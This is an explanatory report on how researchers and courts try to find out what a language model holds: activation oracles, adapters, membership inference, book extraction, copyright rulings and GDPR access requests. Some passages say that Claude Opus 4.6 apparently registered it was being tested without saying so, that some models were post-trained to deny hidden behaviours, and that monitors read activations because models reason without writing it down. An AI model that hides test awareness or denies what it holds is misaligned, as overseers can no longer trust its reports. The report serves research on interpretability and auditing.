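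### Turning activations into text

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and train another one to read its activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that accept activations as part of their input and answer questions about them in plain language. An oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, with the activations inserted at reserved places in its prompt. It is trained to answer questions about other conversations, perform yes-or-no classification tasks, and predict the text before or after the passage that the activations came from. Researchers can then test it on fine-tuned models whose activations were not in its training data, to see whether it can state information that the visible text leaves out.

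This training needs questions with known answers, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided that requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model, V, turns an activation h into a written description, and a second model, R, reconstructs the activation from the description alone. They trained the two together to bring R(V(h)) as close as possible to h, so a description that left out something important would make the reconstruction worse.

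This procedure doesn't directly reward true descriptions. V could describe an activation falsely, and R could still rebuild it as long as V used the same false description every time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they used other methods to check the cases they relied on. For example, when Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which Claude apparently represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

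An oracle's description can be correct even if it didn't come from the weights. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that. If the woman has typed her address into the prompt, an oracle could report the address without detecting anything in the weights. An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

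Even a perfect oracle would read only activations, so it could find the woman's address only if a prompt brought it up.

Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text in the monitors for its deployed models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey explains that models increasingly reason without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. But he and his team don't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors look for signs of misbehaviour as it happens, which seems easier than finding a stored fact that the model may not be using.

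### Testimony and instruments

A model's answer is testimony when it comes from the model's ordinary weights alone. If a researcher trains an adapter or an oracle to extract information from the model, the output is a reading, like that of an instrument. The output of an introspection adapter is also better understood as a reading, even though it is written in the first person, because the researchers' training examples shaped what it reports. Someone using a chat window can get only testimony, since attaching an adapter or reading activations requires access to the model itself.

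The distinction between them is not sharp. Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on a single layer of a Qwen model did 69 percent as well as their full adapter. They conclude that the model was already nearly able to report the information and needed only a small change to do so. They don't claim that their method produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

A model's testimony and an instrument's readings tend to go wrong for different reasons. A model may deny something because post-training taught it to, as with the AuditBench models. Atkinson and colleagues also cite work by Cywiński and colleagues (2025) in which models claimed not to know sensitive facts. An instrument is more likely to repeat what was common in its training examples. Researchers can't detect either kind of error from the wording, so they have to test both the testimony and the readings on cases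 where they know the answer.

A plausible reading may have almost nothing to do with the weights. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover documents from adapters. The documents instructed an AI agent on tasks such as reviewing code. One of their tools converted an adapter's numbers into input for a language model, which wrote a document containing 22.7 percent of the original's key instructions. Given the numbers from an adapter for a different skill, the tool still recovered 22.5 percent, because it was relying on text hints the researchers had also supplied.

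Another tool did use the adapter. Swadha and colleagues attached the adapter to its base model and trained a small additional adapter to make the combination write out the document. It recovered 39 to 44 percent of the key instructions with the right adapter and less than 2 percent with the wrong one. They also measured how much information each tool drew from the adapter:

G = (1/|s|) E[log q(s | Δ) − log q(s | Δ′)].

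Here s is the document, |s| is its length in tokens, Δ is its own adapter and Δ′ is an adapter for another skill. The function q is the probability the tool assigns to the document, and E is the average over many documents and wrong adapters. For a document of 1,000 tokens, the first tool gained about one bit from the adapter, while the second gained more than 5,000. Part of the second figure reflects how much a wrong adapter worsens the tool's predictions. The second tool's gain over using no adapter was about 2,000 bits.

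These good results came from adapters whose training had stored the text of the document. Swadha and colleagues also trained adapters only on answers written with the document at hand, so its text never appeared among the training targets. The same tools recovered only 1 to 2 percent of the instructions from these adapters, although the adapters provided about half the benefit that the full document did. This matters to the official because a model could have acquired a hazardous skill from examples without containing any text that such a tool could recover.

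For these cases, they had an AI agent compare the behavior of the base and adapted models and write down the differences. In a text-based household game, they had taught the models arbitrary habits, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent found the right habit in 10 of 12 attempts. But when an adapter had learned only sensible household play, an agent that could test how often its drafts won wrote equally good instructions without the adapter. A correct description of something guessable, such as Giulia Rossi's first language, does not show where the description came from.

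### From planted facts to pretraining

The best way to get questions with known answers is to train the answers into the model. If a researcher invents a fact and trains it into one copy of a model but not another, a report of the fact should appear only for the first copy. Random facts work best because neither the model nor the tool can guess them. The researcher also has to check that the model learned the fact, as Plunkett and colleagues did when they measured the models' choices before judging their reports. Otherwise, a model that correctly denies having learned the fact could seem to have failed to report it. Success shows only that a method can detect the kind of change the researcher trained in.

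If the model has the woman's address, it probably learned it in pretraining, the long first pass over text that gives the base model most of its knowledge. The methods that work best all rely on the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, as do the neuron-by-neuron comparisons that Shone and Dunlap (2026) use in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* to help auditors find hidden behaviours. Pretraining starts from random weights, so there is no earlier model that differs only in lacking the address. To repeat Goel and colleagues' method for pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain thousands of models on data that differed in known ways.

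Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to train an adapter on fine-tuned copies of a base model and then apply it to the base model itself. Shenoy and colleagues tried this on two AuditBench models. The adapter reported the hidden behaviour in 22 and 26 percent of responses when they added the behaviour only after training the adapter, but in 8 and 10 percent when the base model had it from the start. Without an adapter, the models never reported it, so the method carries over to some extent. But these behaviours also came from fine-tuning, and when they applied an adapter to an ordinary base model, many of its reports were fabricated.

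A planted fact also makes up a far larger share of the weight change being examined than a private address would of a whole model. Goel and colleagues gave each copy a hundred stories about the same event, whereas an address may appear on only a handful of pages among trillions of tokens. If a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight, as Morris and colleagues estimated, one with 70 billion weights holds roughly 250 billion bits. A 30-bit address would be about one part in eight billion of that. Even the small adapters in Swadha and colleagues' experiments were hard to tell apart, because only about 12 percent of the weight change was specific to the skill.

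Reporting that a model has learned nothing about a subject is harder still. Every copy in Goel and colleagues' experiments had learned a topic or a story, so their adapters were never trained to answer that there was nothing to report. If an adapter were attached to a model that had never seen the woman's name, it would probably still produce an answer when asked what the model had learned about her.

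## Copyrighted text: asking the model and testing it

A published book is easier to check than a private address, because anyone can compare a model's output with the original. Copyright lawsuits also give people a strong reason to do so. If a model's answers about any of its contents can be trusted, it should be possible to show this with published books.

A model may retain very little of a book it was trained on, so asking whether it has memorized a book is different from asking whether the book was in its training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter novel in short pieces, but less than 0.4 percent of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. Both novels are in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that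 Meta used to train its Llama models. An accurate answer from the model would be that it was trained on both novels but memorized only the Harry Potter one.

### A missing experiment

The most direct test would be to ask many models whether their weights contain the text of many different books, then compare each answer with how much of the book the model can reproduce, or with a record of its training data. No published study appears to have done this. The experiments on self-knowledge mostly compared models' claims with whether they answered trivia questions correctly, but a model trained on reviews and fan sites could answer questions about Harry Potter's plot without having a page of the novel in its weights.

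Much of the material for such a study already exists. Cooper and colleagues measured extraction for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. An experimenter could ask the chat version of each model about each book in a fresh conversation, then calculate d′ from the hits and false alarms, as Park and colleagues did for trivia. The extraction results come from models that only continue text, so the experimenter would have to measure extraction again in the chat versions. The list should also include invented titles and books published after training, to measure how often a model answers yes about a book it can't have been trained on.

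The main difficulty is that the most heavily memorized books are often popular ones, so a model that answered yes for every bestseller would do fairly well without using any information about its weights. Comparing several models on the same book would control for fame. When Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens at a time, it could reproduce about 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba could reproduce 4 and 6 percent. If Llama answered yes and the others answered no, and the same pattern held for many other books, fame could not explain it, because each book is equally famous whichever model is asked.

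Current models are unlikely to do well. The commercial models that Park and colleagues tested had a d′ below 1 even on trivia, and a company facing copyright suits has a reason to train its model to deny having memorized anything.

### Picking out a passage and filling in a name

Researchers can also test whether a model recognises a book without asking it directly. *DE-COP* (2024) does this with multiple-choice questions. Each question gives the model four versions of a short passage, one copied from the book and three paraphrased, and the model has to pick the original. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, so a model that does much better may have been trained on the text.

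The model may also choose the original passage because of its novelistic style. Suppose the model picks the original for 45 of 100 passages from a book, a score that random guessing would almost never produce. But if it also picks the original for 42 of 100 passages from novels published after its training, most of its success comes from style, and the three-point difference could easily be chance. The test therefore needs control books of similar genre and period, with paraphrases of similar quality, and these are hard to find for an unusual book.

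In a masked-name test, the experimenter deletes a character's name from a passage and asks the model to supply it. The test works best if the passage mentions nobody else and gives few hints. Even then, a model trained on plot summaries may identify the scene and infer who is in it. Widely quoted passages also cause false positives, because a model could have learned them from websites rather than from the book itself. The test is likely to miss obscure books, because a model may have been trained on the whole text once and retained too little to recover a name.

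Both tests' error rates vary from book to book. The songwriter could use the multiple-choice test, with altered copies of his verse as the other options, but few lyrics contain enough names for the masked-name test.

### Why membership tests do little better than chance

A more general approach, called membership inference, tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Most of these tests start from the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text. For a text x of n tokens, the loss is

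ℓ(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Training lowers a model's loss on the training texts, so a text with a low loss may have been in the training data. But a text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict. A model may well have a lower loss on a standard software licence that was not in its training data than on an experimental poem that was.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which most such methods did barely better than chance on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations. Developers typically train a model on each document only once or a few times, among an enormous number of others, so a single document may leave hardly any trace. Documents inside and outside the training data also share a lot of wording, which makes the difference between them less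 meaningful.

Some tests had seemed to work much better. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trace much of the problem to how researchers chose their examples. Researchers often assembled the seen and unseen texts after the model was finished, and the two groups then differed in other ways, such as when they were written. A test can score well on such a collection just by detecting newer vocabulary. Meeus and colleagues ran a simple word-counting classifier on six collections, without using a language model, and found strong differences between seen and unseen texts in all six.

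Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem by controlling the training themselves. They repeated a late 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but replaced selected pieces of the data with documents from 7,814 pairs, matched by subject area and difficulty. The Allen Institute's own run had used the same random seed and otherwise identical data, so it showed how the model would have behaved without those documents.

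Tests that used only the finished model had AUROCs within 0.07 of chance, so at most 0.57. At an AUROC of 0.57, if the scores of seen and unseen documents followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the unseen documents would catch only about 8 percent of the seen ones. Even if half the documents had been in the training data, a flag would be right only about six times in ten.

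A second model for comparison helps a great deal, because it shows how predictable the text is for a model that never saw it. The strongest form of this approach, called LiRA, uses reference models trained with and without the text. It then asks which group the suspect model resembles more:

Λ(x) = p(ℓ(x) | x in training) / p(ℓ(x) | x not in training).

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the text was in the training data. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that LiRA easily beats random guessing on pretrained language models. But training the reference models takes a lot of compute, for the same reason that measuring counterfactual memorization does. Banaei and colleagues found that a reference model trained from a different random seed kept 92 percent of the exact counterfactual's advantage over chance, but an outsider investigating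 a commercial model has no such reference model.

It is also much easier to establish that a model trained on a collection than that it trained on one document. With a close reference model and 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the differences within pairs follow a bell curve, this implies that roughly one pair in five still pointed the wrong way. Such errors average out over a publisher's archive, but not for the songwriter with a single lyric. After Banaei and colleagues put both models through the full official post-training procedure, 89 percent of the average effect remained.

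*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* suggests treating membership as a matter of degree rather than a yes or no, because a text may occur once on the web or thousands of times. It cites earlier work in which tests for memorized text did no better than chance on sequences that appeared only once. Membership inference therefore tends to work best on heavily repeated text, which a model is also most likely to reproduce when simply prompted.

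Successful extraction gives stronger evidence. As *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains, a model can only memorize text that was in its training data. A failed extraction doesn't show that a text was absent. The paper counts near-duplicates as part of the training data too, since models can learn a passage from those alone, as Liu and colleagues found. So if a model can recite a novel, its training data contained the words in some form, though not necessarily the author's own edition.

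### Two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues measured how much of individual books models had memorized. They chose 100 books from Books3 at random and another 100 by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested 14 models on these books in more than 3,000 experiments.

The researchers took a 100-token passage from each book and calculated its extraction probability, which is the probability that the model will produce the last 50 tokens when prompted with the first 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extractable if the probability was at least 0.1 percent, or one success in a thousand tries.

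To describe the whole book, they used a measure called coverage:

coverage(τ) = (characters in at least one 50-token continuation with probability τ or more) / (all characters in the book).

The choice of τ makes a big difference to the result for a heavily memorized book and hardly any for one that the model has barely memorized. The results of Cooper and colleagues for Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim* show this:

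| Model | Book | Coverage at τ = 50% | Coverage at τ = 10% | Coverage at τ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.34% |

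All three models had trained on both books. Most of the 200 books looked more like *Sandman Slim*, with coverage under 2 percent in the larger Llama models even at the lowest cutoff of 0.1 percent. But many had coverage above 10 percent, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984*.

Across passages sampled from all of Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent, but this average doesn't show how memorization varies between books. A model could reach the same figure by memorizing a few sentences from every book or, if the books were equally long, by memorizing 1,200 of them in full and nothing from the others. An average therefore can't show whether a model memorized a particular author's book, though defendants have cited low averages to argue that memorization is a rare bug. One author's success in proving memorization also establishes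 little for other authors, which is why Cooper and colleagues think class actions are a poor way to bring claims about memorization.

The researchers checked for false alarms by running the same procedure where memorization was impossible or very unlikely. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete only widely copied quotations in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The researchers also tested Llama on novels published after its training. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no continuation had a probability above one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. A continuation with a probability above the cutoff of one in a thousand is therefore very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

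The measurements can miss memorized text, especially when the prompt is short. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5 percent when prompted with 50 tokens of the book, and nearly 80 percent with 800 tokens. Some parts of the books could not be extracted however long the prompt was.

Each prompt in the main experiment contained correct text from the book, so high coverage doesn't mean that a user could obtain the book in one piece. But Llama 3.1 70B could start reproducing Harry Potter when given only its opening words, so Cooper and colleagues let it continue from its own output. They had to insert the chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case. Researchers have also extracted training text from commercial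 systems.

### Song lyrics in Munich

The German collecting society GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers, used simpler prompts in its case against OpenAI. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) gives the example of asking ChatGPT for the chorus of Kristina Bach's song "Atemlos". GEMA obtained the lyrics of nine German songs this way, some exact and some slightly altered. On 11 November 2025, the court ruled that the lyrics were in the model, and that both their presence there and their appearance in ChatGPT's answers were reproductions under copyright law.

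The court could compare the lyrics with ChatGPT's replies to simple prompts, without knowing what OpenAI had put in its training data. This reasoning is sound, provided the chatbot wasn't taking the lyrics from a web search. GEMA had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics themselves, not whether it contained them. By Meese's account, the proof was based on the comparison and not on anything ChatGPT said about its own contents.

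OpenAI objected that ChatGPT essentially strings together the most likely words, so the same prompt doesn't always produce the same reply. The court rejected this objection and was right to do so on the question of memorization, since a model can memorize a lyric and still reproduce it only some of the time.

OpenAI also relied on an exception in European copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. The court accepted that the exception covers collecting texts and converting them for training, but held that it doesn't cover reproductions in the model itself. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. A user who provokes a chatbot into copying a text might be responsible instead, but the court did not think simple requests for a chorus amounted to provocation.

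The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in outputs and in the model, to pay damages, and to disclose how much it had used them and what it had earned. A filter might keep the lyrics out of the outputs, but it would not change the weights. The judgment covers only those nine lyrics and is not final. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the case is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. It was still under appeal at the end of July 2026, when the German music site laut.de published *KI-Urteil* (2026).

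That article also reports that GEMA had largely won a second case in Munich, against the AI music company Suno, over six songs including "Atemlos" and "Forever Young". That judgment isn't final either. Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted in the proceedings that it had used "Forever Young" while developing its system. Suno can look up what it used, so its admission is much better evidence about training than a yes from the model would be.

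### Pictures in London

A week before the Munich ruling on ChatGPT, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the model's developer. Getty dropped its main claims about training and outputs during the trial, but still argued that the model was an infringing copy and that Stability AI had unlawfully brought it into the United Kingdom. The judge held that the weights do not store Getty's pictures and that the model is therefore not an infringing copy.

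An essay on Verfassungsblog (2025) had pointed out a few months earlier that models don't store text or images as a hard drive does, yet can reproduce exact training content when prompted. The London court gave weight to the first fact and the Munich court to the second.

The claim that "the weights store no copies" is hard to defend as a general statement about models. If someone can recover a whole novel from a model by typing a few of its words, the rest must be in the weights in some form. But the High Court case concerned an image model, which may have learned how photographs generally look without keeping enough of any one of Getty's pictures to reproduce it. Both judgments could therefore be right about the works before each court, even if the reasoning in one of them is too broad.

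One objection to the Munich approach is that if a model is itself a copy of the books it has memorized, every download may be a further copy. Cooper and colleagues assume, conservatively, that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. They think a court could then treat those downloads as a million potentially infringing distributions of the first Harry Potter novel. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, and a court could also order the destruction of the model. These consequences are a serious argument for changing the law or reading it narrowly, but they don't affect whether the novel is in the weights.

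Getty appealed, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* gives November 2026 as the date of the Court of Appeal hearing.

### When a copy has to be easy to get out

American courts have not yet decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorized. Some early plaintiffs made the broader argument that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, which judges generally rejected. Lemley and Cooper expect that courts applying current law to the narrower question will take a functional approach and find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider that result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Meta and Anthropic, but had no clients as of July 2026.

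By this test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains the first Harry Potter novel but not *Sandman Slim*. The test is practical because it depends on outputs, which both sides can examine. It also relates fairly closely to the harm an author suffers when a model can replace the book, and it avoids treating every faint trace of a text as a copy.

A rights holder could reply that a copy still exists even if it is hard to reach, as Cooper and Grimmelmann argued with their comparison to Google Books. How easily a text can be extracted also depends on the technique. Cooper and colleagues note that a passage with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in random samples can sometimes be recovered at the first attempt with a different decoding rule. The weights are the same in both cases, so the result of a functional test could change because somebody found a better way to prompt the model.

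Filters raise a similar problem. Suppose a company offers a model through a website that blocks long quotations, then publishes the weights. The lyric becomes easier to extract, although the weights are the same. A court would have to decide whether it was judging the product or the weights. Cooper and colleagues see a risk that copyright law will therefore treat openly published models more harshly than closed ones, and they see no good policy reason for the difference.

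The effort needed to extract a text also affects who is responsible. If an ordinary request produces the text, Cooper and colleagues think the case against the developer is strong. If a plaintiff's lawyer has to run thousands of prompts to get one copy, they think the lawyer should bear some of the responsibility. The Munich court similarly distinguished simple prompts from provoked outputs, but it used the distinction to decide who was liable for the outputs. Lemley and Cooper's test would use ease of extraction to decide whether the model contains a copy at all.

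### Articles fetched from the web

A matching output is weaker evidence of training when a chatbot can search the web. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google, alleging that it had trained Gemini's models on the company's articles and that the chatbot had reproduced them. A Hungarian court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose Advocate General, Maciej Szpunar, gave his advice on 3 November 2026. According to the summary in the Court of Justice's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar found no evidence that Google had used the articles for training. Gemini can retrieve articles while answering, so it could reproduce a passage that its weights have never contained.

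Szpunar advised the Court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical and to focus on retrieval. In his view, a chatbot's answer may infringe a press publisher's rights if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. Facts alone aren't protected. A model could therefore correctly state every fact in an article without breaching the publisher's right, which is one reason correct answers about a text are poor evidence in a copyright case.

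Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also discusses training and the trained model, but he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. He concludes that the text and data mining exception generally allows the use of protected works for training. This could help OpenAI in its appeal, although the Munich court objected specifically to reproductions that remain in the model after training.

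The opinion doesn't bind the judges of the Court of Justice, who have begun their deliberations. The Munich court had declined to refer its own questions to them, partly because it expected the Hungarian case to clarify how European law applies to language models. If the judges follow Szpunar and decline to answer the questions about training, the appeal court in Munich will have to decide how the law treats a memorized lyric on its own or refer the question to them.

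## Personal data: what an access request can find out

The songwriter can compare a chatbot's output with his published lyric. The woman who wants to know about her home address can make the same comparison, but it is much less informative because few web pages mention her, the text to extract is a single line, and the chatbot may refuse to discuss anybody's address. In Europe she can write to the company instead. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires organisations to tell people what data they hold about them.

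### What the law entitles her to

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to learn whether an organisation is processing personal data about them. If it is, it must give them a copy of the data and explain, among other things, what it uses the data for, who receives them, how long it will keep them and, as far as it knows, where they came from. The organisation has one month to reply, or three if the request is complicated. It may withhold material if disclosure would harm other people's rights or reveal trade secrets.

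The words "whether or not" make this a demanding right, because a company that holds nothing about the woman must tell her so. That is the claim models are least equipped to make about themselves. But her request goes to the company, and Article 15 doesn't prescribe how the company should find the answer. It can search its files, run tests on the model, or even put her question to its own chatbot and forward the reply, though it would then be responsible for anything the chatbot might have made up.

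An AI company might hold data about her in her account, if she has one, in its training data, and in the model's weights. In its guidance for AI developers, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the French data protection authority, CNIL, compares searching training data to searching any other large dataset, but calls the difficulties with the model itself unprecedented. It recommends that companies state whether they took a request to be about the training data or the model. Otherwise the woman might mistake a reply about the company's files for one about the weights.

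### Whether weights can be personal data

Article 15 covers only personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In July 2024, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models store none. It said that the weights only describe how tokens relate to one another, and that a fragment of a name carries no information about anybody. The authority also thought that extracting training data would usually take too much effort to be a means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, and only such means count under the law.

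If Hamburg is right, nobody can demand access to the weights. People would keep their rights over what users type into a chatbot and what it returns, and developers would still have to follow the law when they train on personal data.

The argument about fragments is flawed because it would also imply that Llama 3.1 70B contains nothing of the novel it can reproduce. The argument about effort is better, since nobody is likely to extract anything about most private people from most models. But that depends on the model and the person, so it doesn't support a rule that language models never store personal data.

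The Irish regulator referred the question to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and noted that they had no common position. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board rejected any general rule. It reasoned that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights and can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about the people in the training data or obtain such data by querying the model, even by accident. National authorities have to assess this case by case. A model designed to reproduce personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, is not anonymous.

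Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) take a similar view in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data*. They argue that some language models are themselves personal data, because they can output training data word for word or in a generalised form. People's rights to access, correct and erase their data would then extend to the information inside the model. The paper is addressed to researchers, who may take on legal duties when they upload such a model to a site like Hugging Face. Hamburg's approach does not cover publishers who release weights without running a chatbot, because they have no prompts or outputs to disclose, even if the weights contain thousands of addresses.

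The EDPB's position fits the experiments on memorization better than Hamburg's does. Under the EDPB's test, a model stops being anonymous once someone can obtain data about even a few people from it by reasonable means. CNIL considers this generally true of large language models trained on public sources, especially where public figures are concerned. If a model has memorized politicians' birthdays, it falls under the GDPR and the woman can ask about it, but that doesn't make it any more likely to contain her address.

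The GDPR's definition of personal data, on which all this depends, is also part of a current reform. The European Commission proposed taking pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, out of the GDPR's scope to make AI training easier. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to leave the definition formally unchanged and write new rules on pseudonymisation instead. They can't start negotiating with the European Parliament until Parliament adopts its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

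### With and without one person's records

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published for public consultation in July 2026, set out three criteria for testing whether data are anonymous. Data meet "No Record Isolation" if no combination of details in them is unique to one person, and "No Linkage" if nobody can match their records with other data about the same people. The third criterion, "No Inference", matters most for a language model because a model usually has no separate records to isolate or match.

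Data meet this criterion if nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from them. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it relies on the data under test, could not have come from general knowledge or data about the general population, and could affect that person's rights or interests when used. The EDPB gives the example "Green is a popular colour". Someone could infer from this that Connor likes green, which would be information about Connor. But the inference is based on a fact about people in general, so the statement is still anonymous.

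The board applies this criterion directly to AI models. A model fails it if someone can prompt the model with what they already know about a person and get new information that is specific and meaningful.

The difficulty is to show what an inference relies on. Ideally, the company would trace how the model arrived at it. Where that is impossible, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions. Suppose D is the original data and D′ is the same data without anything about John Smith. A is the process that turns the data into the thing under test, which for a language model is training. Somebody with background information I tries to infer a fact S about Smith from each version. The comparison is then between

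P(S | A(D), I) and P(S | A(D′), I).

If S follows from both A(D) and A(D′), the inference can't depend on Smith's data, because D′ contains none. If S follows only from A(D), the inference does depend on his data, and A(D) relates to him.

This is close to counterfactual memorization, but D′ leaves out every record about the person instead of a single document, so the result doesn't change when other websites copy the page. By this test, a correct guess at Giulia Rossi's first language would not make the weights personal data, but they would be personal data if training on pages about her raised the probability of her correct house number from one in 500 to one in four.

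No developer will train a second large model for every access request. An older model from before Rossi's page went online could stand in for A(D′), but it would differ in other ways too. When neither tracing nor comparison is possible, the draft offers an easier option, in which the company tries to show that anybody could have drawn the inference from general knowledge. This would work for Rossi's language but not for her house number.

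The EDPB also asks whether an inference is reliable enough for someone to act on. In one of its examples, a dataset allows somebody to infer salaries at a large organisation, but only one of the inferences is right and nobody can tell which. Such a dataset doesn't violate the criterion. The same is true of a model that invents a house number for everyone in a village, even if two or three happen to be right. It would be different if the correct answers stood out, for instance because the model gave them consistently and varied the others.

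Data that fails a criterion isn't automatically personal, since the company can still examine whether anyone could identify a person from it in practice. Whether data is personal can also depend on who has it. This seems to mean that the same weights could be anonymous for a company that can only send prompts through a filter, but personal data for the developer, who can read the token probabilities. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can read those probabilities.

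### What companies are supposed to reply

If a company still has its training data, CNIL suggests searching it for the person first and then testing whether the model has learned what the search found. The company may need her help, because many people share a name and a large collection of web pages is hard to search by keyword. She can supply more information, such as a username or the addresses of pages that mention her, and a developer can prepare for such searches by keeping an index of the pages it collected.

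For generative models, CNIL recommends an internal procedure in which the developer queries the model with prompts carefully selected using information from the person requesting access. The developer may also ask her for prompts that she thinks reveal her data. In an extraction test, for example, she could give the model the beginning of a page about herself and see whether it produces the rest. CNIL warns that a model can produce a correct detail from patterns in other people's data, and that a web search or an attached database may have supplied the text.

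If the company has verified that the model memorized data about her, CNIL says it must confirm this. If she asked for a copy, the company should also send her the results of its investigation, with examples of the outputs. If it couldn't verify memorization but can't rule it out, CNIL recommends telling her that the model may have memorized data about her. If the company finds information about her in training data it has kept, it should tell her that too, and add that the model may have stored the information.

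This is a much better standard than a model's own yes or no, because a company that searches and finds nothing doesn't then claim that the model contains nothing. CNIL acknowledges that, with today's methods, a company generally can't find everything a model has memorized about someone unless that person helps. But "we can't rule it out" is true of nearly everyone whose name has appeared online. A company could send that sentence to every applicant without running any tests, and the woman couldn't tell. The reply would be more useful if it listed the prompts the company tried and how many times it tried each one.

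CNIL also lets companies consider cost and complexity. Its guidance describes how requests should work, but the few cases on record went differently.

### What OpenAI has replied

In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used to train any model. Dissatisfied with the response, they complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes what followed. In October 2024, OpenAI sent the complainant a copy of the data it held and some information about how it trains its models. When the complainant objected that their data were still not easily accessible, OpenAI explained that it has no index linking its training data to particular people. It can search for a verified identifier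 such as an email address, but its search for this person had found nothing.

OpenAI added that such a search can't find every passage that relates to someone. A page with the woman's street and house number need not include her email address, and some websites write email addresses as "name at example dot nl" to defeat automated collection. The search was therefore good evidence about one string of characters in the training data, but poor evidence about what else the data included about her. It also didn't test the weights, which could still have contained facts from pages without her email address. The Data Protection Commission treated the complaint as resolved after the complainant did not reply by its deadline.

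The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports a broader examination of OpenAI's practice by the federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta privacy offices. It covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI gave people access to personal information in its training data only if it could verify that the information related directly and uniquely to them. Otherwise it told them only whether their name appeared in the data. Someone with a common name, such as John Smith, would almost certainly be told that it did.

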